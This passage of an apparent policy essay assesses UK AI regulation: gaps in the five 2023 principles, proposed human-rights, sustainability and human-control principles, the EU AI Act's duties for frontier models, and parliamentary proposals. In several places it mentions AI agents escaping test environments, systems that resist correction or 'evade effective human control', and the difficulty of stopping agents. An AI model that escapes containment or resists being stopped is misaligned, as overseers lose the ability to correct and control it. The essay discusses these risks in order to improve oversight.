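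The remedies are less useful for jobs and gradual disempowerment. A firm that replaced four trainees with software could truthfully report a negligible effect on the labour market, even if ten thousand other firms did the same. Monitoring the whole economy would be more informative. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. But both are harder to measure than air pollution, and Smuha acknowledges the same difficulty with interests such as the rule of law. Assessments also take time and money, and opponents of a useful hospital system could sue to delay it, so a sensible law would exempt small and low-risk projects.

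A group that goes to court also needs a definite rule to enforce. In 2015 the environmental charity ClientEarth won a Supreme Court order for new air quality plans because the government was breaching legal limits on nitrogen dioxide. The five principles set no limits of this kind, so even a group with the right to sue over them would find it hard to prove a breach.

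## Whether a longer list of principles would help

Question 6 of the consultation asked what was missing from the five principles, and many respondents named further principles. The UK government reported requests for seven additions: human rights, sustainability, data quality, operational resilience, education and literacy, alignment with other countries' rules, and systemic risks together with wider effects on society. It did not say how many respondents wanted each one, and it added none of them.

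### The government's reply

Ministers expected regulators to apply the principles in line with Britain's existing laws and values, including its commitments to human rights and environmental sustainability. They saw no need to name either one in the list because "aspects of these values and rules" were already in law that regulators had to follow. They said operational resilience was already part of the safety principle, and they left systemic risks to their central monitoring team.

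On data quality, the government answered a slightly different question, replying that the principles of transparency, fairness and accountability covered "data protection", and that data protection law applied wherever AI developers used personal data. Data protection overlaps with data quality, since the law requires personal data to be accurate. But an engineering firm might train a model on readings from faulty sensors on a bridge, and the law would not cover those readings because they are not personal data. Records can also be accurate and lawfully held but still be a poor guide, as the hiring records behind the tool that rejected Ms Smith may have been.

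The reply to these questions did not mention education and literacy, although more than a third of respondents to a later question thought education and training would help consumers use AI more safely. Ministers dealt with international alignment elsewhere, as a matter of technical standards and trade. It was reasonable to leave both education and international alignment off the list, because they are jobs for a government. A company that sells recruitment software cannot comply with "education" in the way it can comply with "fairness".

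The argument that existing law makes a human rights principle unnecessary would also rule out principles that ministers kept. Fairness and accountability are both on the list, although the Equality Act already prohibits discrimination and data protection law already requires organisations to keep records and assess risks. Ministers evidently thought a principle could be useful where a law existed, perhaps because it would prompt a regulator to explain how the law applies to AI. If so, they needed another reason to leave out human rights.

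### Human rights and the fairness principle

The Equality and Human Rights Commission had raised this objection before the government replied. According to Computer Weekly's *UK AI plans offer ‘inadequate’ human rights protection, says EHRC*, the commission broadly supported the white paper's approach but found too little in it about human rights. The white paper mentioned human rights explicitly only under fairness, as one of several considerations and in connection with discrimination. The commission welcomed the fairness principle but said that it "does not cover the full and broad range of human rights" in British law.

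Suppose the police use live facial recognition at every political demonstration in a city, and the software is equally accurate for every ethnic group. Nobody suffers discrimination, but some people stay at home because they don't want the police to have a record of their politics. The harm is to privacy and freedom of assembly.

The government has a good answer in this case. The fairness principle is worded more broadly than its name suggests, because it also says that AI systems should not undermine people's legal rights. The Human Rights Act 1998 gives protesters rights against the police, and it also binds regulators, because they are public authorities.

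The government's answer, that regulators must follow human rights law, works less well for private companies. A warehouse firm might use cameras to guess its workers' moods and send a warning to anyone who looks bored, treating men and women of all backgrounds alike. The Human Rights Act does not directly bind the firm, so its workers would have to rely on data protection and employment law, which protect some of the same interests but were not written to protect all of them.

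A human rights principle would have required a regulator writing guidance on workplace AI to consider whether monitoring workers' faces is acceptable at all, as well as whether it works equally well on everyone. But it would not have given the workers a new claim against the firm.

Adding a principle would also have cost money. The commission complained that the white paper already gave it unfunded work outside its business plan, in particular by expecting it to publish guidance within 12 months. Although the commission had the best case for adding a principle, it did not think that a principle would be enough. It predicted that the whole scheme would fail if regulators did not get enough money, and it called for better routes to redress, which at the time varied by sector.

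### Sustainability and the electricity that AI uses

The environmental case for an addition has become stronger since 2023. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports projections that the International Energy Agency (IEA) published in November 2026. The agency expects the world's data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, double the current level, mainly because of AI. Their carbon dioxide emissions would rise by 70 per cent. Emissions per unit of electricity would therefore fall by about 15 per cent, so cleaner power would offset only a small part of the growth.

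The figure has risen slightly. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* earlier projected that data centre electricity consumption would rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, or around 3 per cent of global electricity demand. The agency warned that growth would depend on how investors felt about AI. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) reports that consumption rose 17 per cent in a single year, even though each AI task was using less energy.

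Three per cent of the world's electricity is a modest share, and data centres also run email, banking and films. But Evans (2026), in *IEA*, notes that, according to the same November outlook, global carbon dioxide emissions might have peaked in 2025, in which case emissions from data centres would be growing while the total fell. Emissions also depend heavily on the source of the power. By 2030, according to Kitson, natural gas should supply around 60 per cent of the electricity for American data centres and coal nearly half of that for AI data centres in China, while renewables should meet around 70 per cent of the need in the European Union.

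Suppose the white paper had included a sixth principle, that AI should be environmentally sustainable, and a developer wanted to build a large data centre outside Leeds. It is hard to find a regulator that could use the principle to do much about the electricity the data centre would use.

Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, oversees the companies that generate, carry and sell power. It can influence the rules for connecting to the grid, but the data centre is a customer of those companies. If ministers asked Ofgem to apply an AI principle within its remit, it would naturally look at how energy companies use AI, for instance to forecast demand. The Environment Agency issues permits for large backup generators in England, but does not limit how much electricity a site takes from the grid. The local council can consider environmental effects when deciding whether to allow the building,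 but it does so under planning law. The Prime Minister's Office says the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centres under new rules, but those rules concern cyberattacks.

None of these bodies is responsible for the total electricity that AI uses. If the developer built in Ohio instead, and British customers used the model over the internet, no British regulator would have any say over the power stations that supplied it.

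On sustainability, the government's reply is fairly convincing, at least for power generated in Britain. A power station that burns gas must pay for its carbon emissions under Britain's emissions trading scheme, whatever the electricity is used for. Because the damage comes from burning the fuel, a law about fuel can address it without mentioning AI.

A sustainability principle could still influence smaller decisions. A health regulator might advise hospitals to choose the model that uses the least power while doing the job safely. Suppose a hospital summarises a million letters a year, and a large model uses 3 watt-hours per letter while a small one uses 0.3. The small model would save 2,700 kilowatt-hours a year, about as much electricity as one British household uses. The saving is worthwhile if the summaries are equally good, but it would take an enormous number of such hospitals to offset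 one large data centre. The most important decisions are where to build data centres and how to generate their power, and the regulators named in the white paper do not make those decisions.

### What other lists include

In 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed five ethical principles for AI in every sector, which took a longer view than Britain's five principles of 2023. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK* reproduces the committee's list. It included developing AI for the common good, a right for all citizens to an education that would let them flourish alongside AI, and a rule against giving AI the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" people. None of these three ideas was among the 2023 principles. The committee intended its list as a guide for regulation, not as legislation.

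The British list also left out parts of the list it was modelled on, the five principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2019. One OECD principle covered inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, and another covered human rights, democratic values and fairness. Ministers kept fairness and dropped most of the rest of these two principles. Respondents who asked for human rights and sustainability were therefore asking for what the OECD list already included.

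The OECD revised its principles in 2024 and now mentions environmental sustainability explicitly. It also says that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, adopted a recommendation in 2021 with ten principles, including sustainability, human oversight, and awareness and literacy. The G7's Hiroshima principles of 2023 are for organisations that develop advanced AI. Britain has signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024, a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

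| List | Environment | Democracy | Human oversight | Power to shut a system down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2023 | No | No | Oversight, not specifically by humans | No |
| OECD, revised 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UNESCO, 2021 | Yes | Mentioned, but not a principle | Yes | No |
| G7 Hiroshima, 2023 | As a problem for AI to help solve | In the introduction | No | No |
| Council of Europe, 2024 | No | Yes | Oversight, not specifically by humans | No, but states must consider banning some uses |

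Two lists of principles can both mention the environment but address different things. UNESCO treats AI as a possible cause of environmental damage, and recommends against using it where the damage would be disproportionate. The G7 asks developers to work on "the world's greatest challenges", including the climate crisis. A company could follow the G7 principle by building a model that designs better batteries, even if it powered the model with coal.

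The length of a list also has little to do with its legal force. The Council of Europe's text binds the states that ratify it, but not companies, and the other three are voluntary. Britain belongs to the OECD and the G7 and was a member of UNESCO in 2021. Through these memberships it had endorsed sustainability, democratic values and human oversight, but this gave British regulators no new powers over AI developers.

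The British choice of headings was fairly typical of its time. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) surveyed 84 documents and sorted their contents into 11 values. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Sustainability appeared in only 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6. No value appeared in all 84, and documents that used the same word often meant different things by it.

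A larger survey, *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), reviewed 200 guidelines and found much the same common themes, led by transparency, safety and reliability, fairness, privacy and accountability. Such counts are a good record of what guideline writers thought worth mentioning, but they are poor evidence of what matters, because guidelines borrow from one another and most of those in the 2019 survey came from rich countries. Few people were worried about AI's electricity use in 2019, which may be why so few documents mentioned it.

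### Human control and the Manchester Compact

The newest candidate for the list is human control. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham proposed four "guardrails" as the basis of the Manchester Compact between the G20 countries. In the version from the Prime Minister's Office, they are:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
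3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

Burnham went slightly further when he described the four principles to MPs, suggesting that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. In the transcript that Byrne published, he calls the principles "the start of a conversation". The AI Security Institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

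The compact overlaps with the British list rather than simply extending it. Its second guardrail is a version of the transparency principle aimed at developers, and its third could be a way of enforcing accountability. But it has nothing on discrimination and gives no one a way to challenge a decision, so it would not help Ms Smith. Its guardrails are about the most capable models, and ministers would still need the older principles, or something like them, for recruitment tools and credit scores.

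Human control is not a new idea either. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) found it in 69 per cent of the 36 prominent documents it compared. Much of the material on human control concerned a person's right to have a human review an automated decision, which is quite different from stopping a system that resists correction.

The safety principle already covers a system that ignores its instructions, but the first guardrail would also cover one that follows them and that nobody knows how to stop. A payments company might run AI agents that have behaved perfectly for a year, although nobody has worked out how to stop them. A regulator might find no fault under the safety principle until the agents go wrong, because they are functioning as intended. Under a principle of control, the company would already be at fault. A regulator could check by asking staff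 to halt every agent and timing how long it took, which makes this requirement easier to test than most of those in the five principles.

That test works for agents that stop when told to. But for the most advanced models, the difficulty is technical. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute told Burnham there are "no known methods" for making a model act consistently as its developers intend.

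The guardrail also doesn't specify who should have control. A model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's network is doing what its user wants. The developer might want it to refuse, the government might want a record of the attempt, and the hospital might want the model never to have been trained. Control by the wrong people can itself be dangerous. An AI system that always obeyed a small group of officials would satisfy a crude version of the principle while helping them take power from everyone else.

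Controls can conflict with the other principles as well. A switch that lets a company's staff stop a system can also let an intruder stop it, so the switch may weaken security. If AI runs a ventilator or balances an electricity grid, shutting it down may do more harm than the fault that prompted the shutdown. That is presumably why the OECD added "safely" to its wording.

The fourth guardrail is the vaguest, and it may have a downside. When the European Commission consulted on a draft of the G7 principles in 2023, Davies objected to the principle on solving the world's greatest challenges. In *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*, he warned that it could encourage "ethical offsets", in which companies use good applications of AI in one place to excuse harm in another. Helping to find a cancer drug is valuable, but it does not make a developer's next model easier to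 control.

### Whether naming a value changes anything

Supporters of a longer list can point out that omissions affect what regulators do. The white paper explicitly excluded environmental sustainability from the framework, so a regulator would have had trouble justifying staff time spent on the energy use of AI. When ministers asked regulators in 2024 to publish their plans for AI, it was natural for those plans to follow the five principles. A sixth principle would probably have led regulators to cover it in their plans too, and a regulator is easier to criticise for not doing something it has publicly promised.

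A longer list would have had more effect if ministers had introduced the proposed duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles. The UK government reported that most respondents supported the duty, although nearly a quarter said regulators would need more resources to carry it out. With the duty in force, a court could have asked whether a regulator had considered each added principle. Ministers never introduced it, so any added principle would have been as voluntary as the rest.

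In November 2026, Burnham announced the principle of human control together with a new Cabinet committee on AI, and the Prime Minister's Office mentioned £500 million from the Budget for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This does not show that naming a value attracts money, because the Budget came before the announcement. More likely, alarm about the technology led to both the principle and the spending. The committee is better evidence that naming a value has practical effects, since Burnham set it up at the same time and will chair it, but it is too early to know what it will do.

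One argument against a longer list is that it would create more conflicts between principles. Five principles make ten pairs, and twelve would make 66. Most of these pairs would seldom clash, but some would clash often. For example, testing a recruitment tool on more groups of people makes it fairer but uses more electricity. The five principles already leave regulators to settle such conflicts without any order of priority, and each new principle would give firms another respectable reason for doing what they preferred.

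Regulators can also attend to only so much. The Equality and Human Rights Commission could not afford its share of the work on five principles. With twelve, it might have published brief guidance on each and had no staff left to investigate employers.

On balance, human rights and human control are the principles most worth adding. Each would direct attention to harms that a regulator could easily overlook under the existing principles, and each could lead to specific guidance, for instance on workplace cameras or on how quickly staff must be able to stop an AI agent. The case for adding sustainability is weaker, because the regulators that received the principles can do little about it, and energy and planning law can do more. Addressing systemic risks requires somebody with information about many firms at once, which a new principle would not provide.

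Davies, who responded to the G7 consultation for the organisation Connected by Data, proposed only one new principle, on involving affected communities in decisions about AI. Most of Davies's other comments were about the wording of principles already in the draft. Under the draft, developers would "work towards" sharing information about incidents, and Davies wanted them to commit to it. They would also label AI-generated content "where possible and appropriate", but Davies wanted labels to be the default, with exceptions listed explicitly. A developer that left off a label would then have to point to a listed exception, and could no longer just say that labelling had not been appropriate.

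## What binding duties and powers add

A labelling rule with listed exceptions, like the one Davies proposed, makes it easy to see when a developer has broken it. But the G7 principles are voluntary, so the developer would face nothing worse than criticism. A law can add a penalty, and it can give officials the power to inspect a model or stop its release, which better wording cannot do. The EU already has such a law for the most capable models. In autumn 2026, two committees of the British Parliament called for new laws in Britain, one concerned mainly with the safety of frontier AI and the other with human rights.

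### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A provider is roughly a developer that puts its model on the European market. A model usually counts as having systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, though its provider can argue that it is an exception. The European Commission can also add a model below that threshold, for instance because it has very many users.

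By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, just below the threshold, and about 1.2 × 10²⁵ to train on 20 trillion, just above it. The two resulting models might be almost equally capable. Better training methods can also produce a stronger model from the same computing power, and Hacker and colleagues note that the threshold is already under scrutiny for revision.

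The provider of a model in this class must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Providers of general-purpose models more widely have other duties, such as giving information to companies that build on their models. Such information could have helped Quantum, the company behind the biased tool that rejected Ms Smith's job application, to find out what the foundation model was bad at.

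Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can demand documents from a provider, evaluate its model, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

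The Act therefore binds developers and lets a public authority stop them, which the five British principles did not. It does less to settle how much risk is acceptable. The Commission's 2025 Code of Practice explains how providers can comply, but companies that sign it still write their own criteria for acceptable risk, as OpenAI did with its "critical" threshold. They now have to justify those criteria to the Commission, and officials can challenge them.

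### The four risks in the Code of Practice

The code names four risks that every company signing its safety chapter must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Naming specific risks matters in practice because a developer cannot comply by testing for cyberattacks while ignoring biological weapons. But critics object that the list largely leaves out fundamental rights. The Act's definition of systemic risk does include effects on fundamental rights, and companies following the code are expected to look for further risks of that kind. Companies will probably pay less attention to risks they have to identify themselves than to those they must assess by name.

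Hacker and colleagues count large-scale discrimination, large-scale factual errors and harmful interactions between AI systems among the systemic risks that the Act overlooks. For example, a widely used model could mark women down when it screens job applications and again when it scores loans, even if it helped no one build a weapon or break into a network, manipulated no one, and stayed under human control. The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but these apply to the recruitment tool, not the general-purpose model behind it.

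The British list has almost the opposite omission. It includes fairness among its five principles but does not mention weapons, which are covered only if the safety principle is read broadly.

Another European law, the Digital Services Act, uses a different list of risks and a different threshold. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the risks they must assess include harm to fundamental rights and to elections. Hacker and colleagues think it identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act. A threshold based on users would suit the example of the AI assistant that shifted one vote in 200. That assistant was dangerous because 20 million people used it, regardless of how much computing power its training took. But the Digital Services Act has no core definition of systemic risk, and critics say this leaves the term's meaning open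 to political pressure and negotiation with the platforms.

The direct cost of the AI Act's duties for these models falls mainly on a few large companies, since hardly anyone else can afford to train one. The Commission needs staff who can judge the quality of a company's tests. Without them, the duties could become what some scholars call "risk theatre", in which companies produce impressive documents and nobody knows whether the models are safer. The duties apply to models on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

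### The ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth*

British officials have no powers like the Commission's. The AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' consent. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that this does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that it will hear about an incident, or that anyone will act if it and the developer disagree about whether a model is safe.

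The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth*, identifies ten gaps. The table sorts them by which of the four coverage tests each mainly concerns: naming the risk, binding someone who can reduce it, specifying what they must do, or enforcing that duty in time.

| Gap | Main test | What can happen because of it |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Specifying what to do | Two careful developers accept very different risks |
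| No legal power to get access to models | Enforcement | A developer can refuse to let the institute test a model |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Enforcement | The public has to take a developer's word for its test results |
| Too little control over training, containment and internal use | Binding the right people | A developer uses a dangerous model for months before any rule applies |
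| No safety evidence required before release | Specifying what to do | A developer releases a model without arguing that it is safe |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Enforcement | Officials never hear that an agent escaped a test |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Enforcement | Officials find a serious danger and can only ask the company to act |
| Too few safeguards for irreversible release | Enforcement | Officials act after thousands of people have downloaded the model |
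| Inadequate liability and redress | Binding the right people | An employer pays for a fault in the developer's model |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Enforcement | An engineer keeps quiet about a bad test result |

Some of the gaps fit more than one row of tests. Liability, for example, also affects enforcement, and defining acceptable harms partly involves naming them. But six of the ten are mainly about enforcement, and none is mainly about an unnamed risk. This is good evidence that adding more principles would do little to address the risks of frontier models. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of AI, because the committee was looking at dangers that the safety principle already covers on a broad reading. A committee studying employment might have found more risks that aren't named in any principle.

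Closing only one gap would often achieve little. If ministers could halt a release but had no right to examine the model, they would have to rely on newspaper reports or the company itself for information. If they had both powers but no standard for using them, the company could argue in court that the decision was arbitrary. The committee says that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. Sir Frank Layfield wanted something similar for nuclear power in 1986.

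Protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents should have fairly small drawbacks. Requiring evidence of safety before release has larger ones, because it can delay useful products along with dangerous ones. A legal right of access could also damage the cooperation the institute now relies on, if companies started sending lawyers to meetings and handing over only what the law required. But the institute currently has no recourse if a company stops cooperating.

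### Five approaches to the same attack

The committee thinks closing the gaps may take five approaches at once, because each has limitations on its own. The earlier example of a criminal using an AI model to break into a hospital's network shows what each could contribute.

Targeted rules for known risks could require the developer to test how well its model attacks networks, but they would not help with an ability that nobody had thought to test for. A general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, like employers' general duty to keep workers safe, would also cover new abilities. But a court might have to decide which precautions were reasonable, possibly years after the attack.

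A framework of digital rights could give patients a remedy if the attacker published their records, but the remedy would come too late to keep the records private. A law making it a crime to misuse a model would apply to the attacker directly. It might add little in this case, because breaking into a hospital's network is already a crime and the difficulty is catching the attacker. An international convention could bind a developer in another country if that country joined and enforced it.

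The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee therefore asks the government for a strategy that explains how existing and new laws would work together. The request is sensible, but a strategy can become a reason to put off simpler measures. Parliament can, for example, protect engineers who report dangers without first settling the terms of a world convention.

### The Joint Committee's AI Bill

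The Joint Committee on Human Rights focused on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, and found existing law "patchy and confused". Its proposed AI Bill would cover the whole supply chain and many more kinds of AI than the EU's duties for general-purpose models do.

The Bill would sort AI systems by risk. According to Rijo, low-risk uses would have lighter obligations, and the committee's examples include shopping, planning social events and simple administrative tasks. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could provide or deploy them. Everyone in the supply chain for such a system would have a due diligence duty to look for unacceptable risks to human rights and prevent them. How much each had to do would depend on its role and how serious the risk was.

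The Joint Committee on Human Rights suggests banning subliminal techniques, software that infers people's emotions, and inappropriate uses of profiling or biometric data, with a public consultation on the exact list. It also wants a single independent regulator that could write codes of practice, monitor harms across the economy and punish companies.

Ms Smith would be much better off under this Bill. Count Your Pennies, the accountancy firm that rejected her, would probably have to tell her that it used AI and what it used it for, which would give her a reason to suspect the tool. Quantum and the developer of the foundation model would have their own duties, so the accountancy firm would not be solely responsible. If the law classed recruitment tools as high-risk, someone would have to approve this one before it could be used. The ban on inferring emotions would also help the warehouse workers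 whose employer uses cameras to guess their moods.

Beyond these everyday uses, the committee's ban would cover developing and providing very powerful systems, such as artificial general intelligence or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), that risk causing widespread and very serious harm. That includes systems able to "evade effective human control". The ban would force a developer to wait until it can control a model, which the safety principle, read broadly, only allows it to do.

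But someone would have to decide which models present that risk, and the tests for it are not reliable. The ban might cover models whose agents have already escaped from a test environment if it is read strictly, but on a lenient reading it might not apply until a model had shown that it could evade control, which could be too late.

Rijo notes that the committee prefers to put broad principles in the Act and the detail in codes, which a regulator can update faster than Parliament can amend a law. The Bill would therefore keep principles and give them legal force. This resembles the layered system of rules and principles that Julia Black recommends for financial regulation. The main difference from 2023 is that companies, not just regulators, would have to follow the principles.

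A drawback of putting the detail in codes is that Parliament could pass the Bill without deciding which measure of fairness a recruitment tool must meet, leaving that choice to the new regulator. The regulator would at least make a single choice, which Quantum could look up before designing the tool.

Of the binding duties and powers, prior approval could do the most harm. Suppose a diagnostic tool would save five lives a month and approval takes six months. If the tool is safe, 30 people die during the delay whom it would have saved. If it has a fault that would have killed more people than it saved, the delay prevents more deaths than it causes. Whether approval does more good than harm depends on how often regulators catch harmful systems and how quickly they approve safe ones. Medicines regulators face the same problem, but they have decades of clinical trials to learn from.

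A new regulator would also overlap with at least 13 existing ones, and might hire away the few AI specialists they have. Business Quarter reports that the government's reply to the committee, published on 20 November, emphasised the role of those existing regulators. Relying on them is reasonable for hospitals and banks, whose regulators know them well, but none of them fully covers foundation models.

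### The government's position at the end of 2026

Ministers have not ruled out new law. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote to the business committee's chair on 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan (2026)). But at that autumn's Labour conference he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese (2026)). The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants international agreement first, and Business Quarter reports that the government has no timetable for an AI Bill.

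Labour had earlier sounded more definite. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* quotes Peter Kyle, the former technology secretary, promising to put voluntary codes "on a statutory footing" and to make frontier companies release their safety data.

The government also opposes a narrower bill, which would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the Joint Committee, introduced it on 8 September. More than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, asked Burnham to support it, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*).

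Ministers have been more willing to act on cybersecurity. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services and some of their suppliers to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Officials would learn that a hospital had been attacked, but the requirement is not a general duty on AI developers to report that their models had escaped or helped an attacker. The proposed clause that Smith reported would go further by letting officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, which could close the gap on access to models.

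### The case for waiting

The argument that rules will date quickly is strong. Researchers were questioning the EU's computing threshold before it had been properly put into practice. A British law that required particular tests in 2026 might miss the main danger of 2028.

Another argument is that rules burden small firms most, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A £50,000 assessment would cost a company like Quantum that earned £500,000 from its tool a tenth of that income. It would cost a company with an income of £5 billion 0.001 per cent. Large developers might benefit if the rules kept smaller competitors out. In a Lords debate in June, a speaker said the government feared impeding growth and tended to point to the damage that regulation had done to innovation in Europe (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

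Ministers also still prefer to regulate AI at the point of use. In April, Narayan told Parliament that this was right for "the vast majority of AI systems" (Parallel Parliament), wording that leaves room for exceptions.

A British law might not bind the developers who matter most. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that most of them are outside British jurisdiction. Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it and British copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model.

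The lawyers whom Breese cites think this overstates the law. John Buyers of the firm CMS said that a developer could lawfully train a model on licensed material or its own. Training on other material may infringe copyright, but this usually leads to a civil claim by the owner, which is very different from a ban. Such a claim may achieve little, as Getty Images' case against Stability AI suggests. Getty dropped its complaint about training after accepting that there was no evidence that it took place in Britain. If developers can avoid British copyright law by training abroad, they could avoid a British ban on training the same way.

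International agreement would, in theory, deal with this better. Companies could follow one set of standards in every country, and would have less reason to move to the one with the weakest rules. The Manchester Compact could be a step towards this, but Burnham hopes to agree it at the G20 summit, which is not until November 2027.

### The replies

A lack of regulation can put people off using AI, which weakens the argument that regulation harms growth by discouraging development. A hospital, for example, might sensibly refuse to buy a system that nobody independent has checked. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says AI could add up to £400 billion a year to output after ten years, but argues that Britain will not get the full benefit unless people trust AI. It is uncertain how much a lack of regulation reduces use, and a badly designed law could reduce both trust and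 investment.

Small firms can also have lighter duties. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk apply to almost no small firms, and the Joint Committee would set lighter requirements for low-risk systems. Quantum would still face some costs under the Joint Committee's Bill, because a small company can do serious harm with a recruitment tool.

Intervening only after a product reaches its users can be too late. In a Commons exchange in May, recorded by Westminster Brief, a minister cited existing rules on the use of AI and new powers over chatbots. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds replied that the AI Security Institute's tests before release had not prevented Grok, an AI system that can generate images, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. Her example supports a power to require changes before release, but it does not show that compulsory testing would have worked, because testing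 helps only if someone acts on the results.

Britain can also bind foreign companies that want British customers. The EU's duties apply to an American provider that puts its model on the European market, and the Joint Committee's ban would cover providing dangerous systems as well as developing them. But Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, so a developer might stop selling there rather than redesign its model, leaving British firms without access to it.

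International agreement may not come, so the weakest argument for waiting is that it has to come first. In September, Burnham called at the United Nations for a single set of global principles and standards, hours after President Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). By late November, Burnham was borrowing Trump's word "guardrails" (transcript published by Byrne), so the two governments may be closer than they were. Britain itself has been slow to join some agreements. As of September, it had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*).

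If the G20 reached agreement in November 2027 and Parliament then took a year to pass a law, the delay would be two years. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every five months, it would grow about 28-fold in that time. That trend may not last, and detailed rules also go out of date faster when technology changes quickly. Burnham himself accepted that governments might need to start introducing safeguards before the summit, Business Quarter reports.

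These arguments favour passing some laws sooner than others. A duty to report serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers and a power to inspect and stop a model do not depend on predicting what the next model will do. None of them would prevent Britain from signing an international agreement later, and incident reports would help officials decide what the agreement should contain. Thresholds for computing power and lists of compulsory tests are more likely to become outdated, so it makes sense to put them in codes that a regulator can revise.

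### Risks that none of the three reaches

A company could comply with the AI Act, close its share of the ten gaps and satisfy the Joint Committee's Bill, and still contribute to some of the harms that the five principles miss. The ten employers who reject the same 100 people could each use an approved tool and carry out due diligence. The Joint Committee's regulator might notice the pattern, since it would monitor harms across the economy. But it would need to know which employers shared a model and have the power to make some of them switch. Hacker and colleagues propose explicitly including collective harms in assessments of systemic risk, which would at least make someone responsible for looking for them.

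The voting assistant is a hard case. The EU's list includes "harmful manipulation", but the code defines this as a strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, and the assistant's slant was accidental. A law requiring the developer to test for political bias could help, but Parliament would first have to agree on what counts as an impartial answer about tax policy.

None of the three would do much for a graduate whom an accountancy firm never considers because software now prepares the accounts, since that software could be safe, approved and properly documented. Nor would any of them limit the political influence of technology companies that grew rich by selling such software.

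Even the Commission's power to recall a model does nothing about copies that people have already downloaded. If nobody knows how to control a more capable system, a law can forbid companies to build it but cannot provide a way to control it. Britain could enforce such a ban perfectly and still be harmed if a developer in another country built the system and lost control of it.
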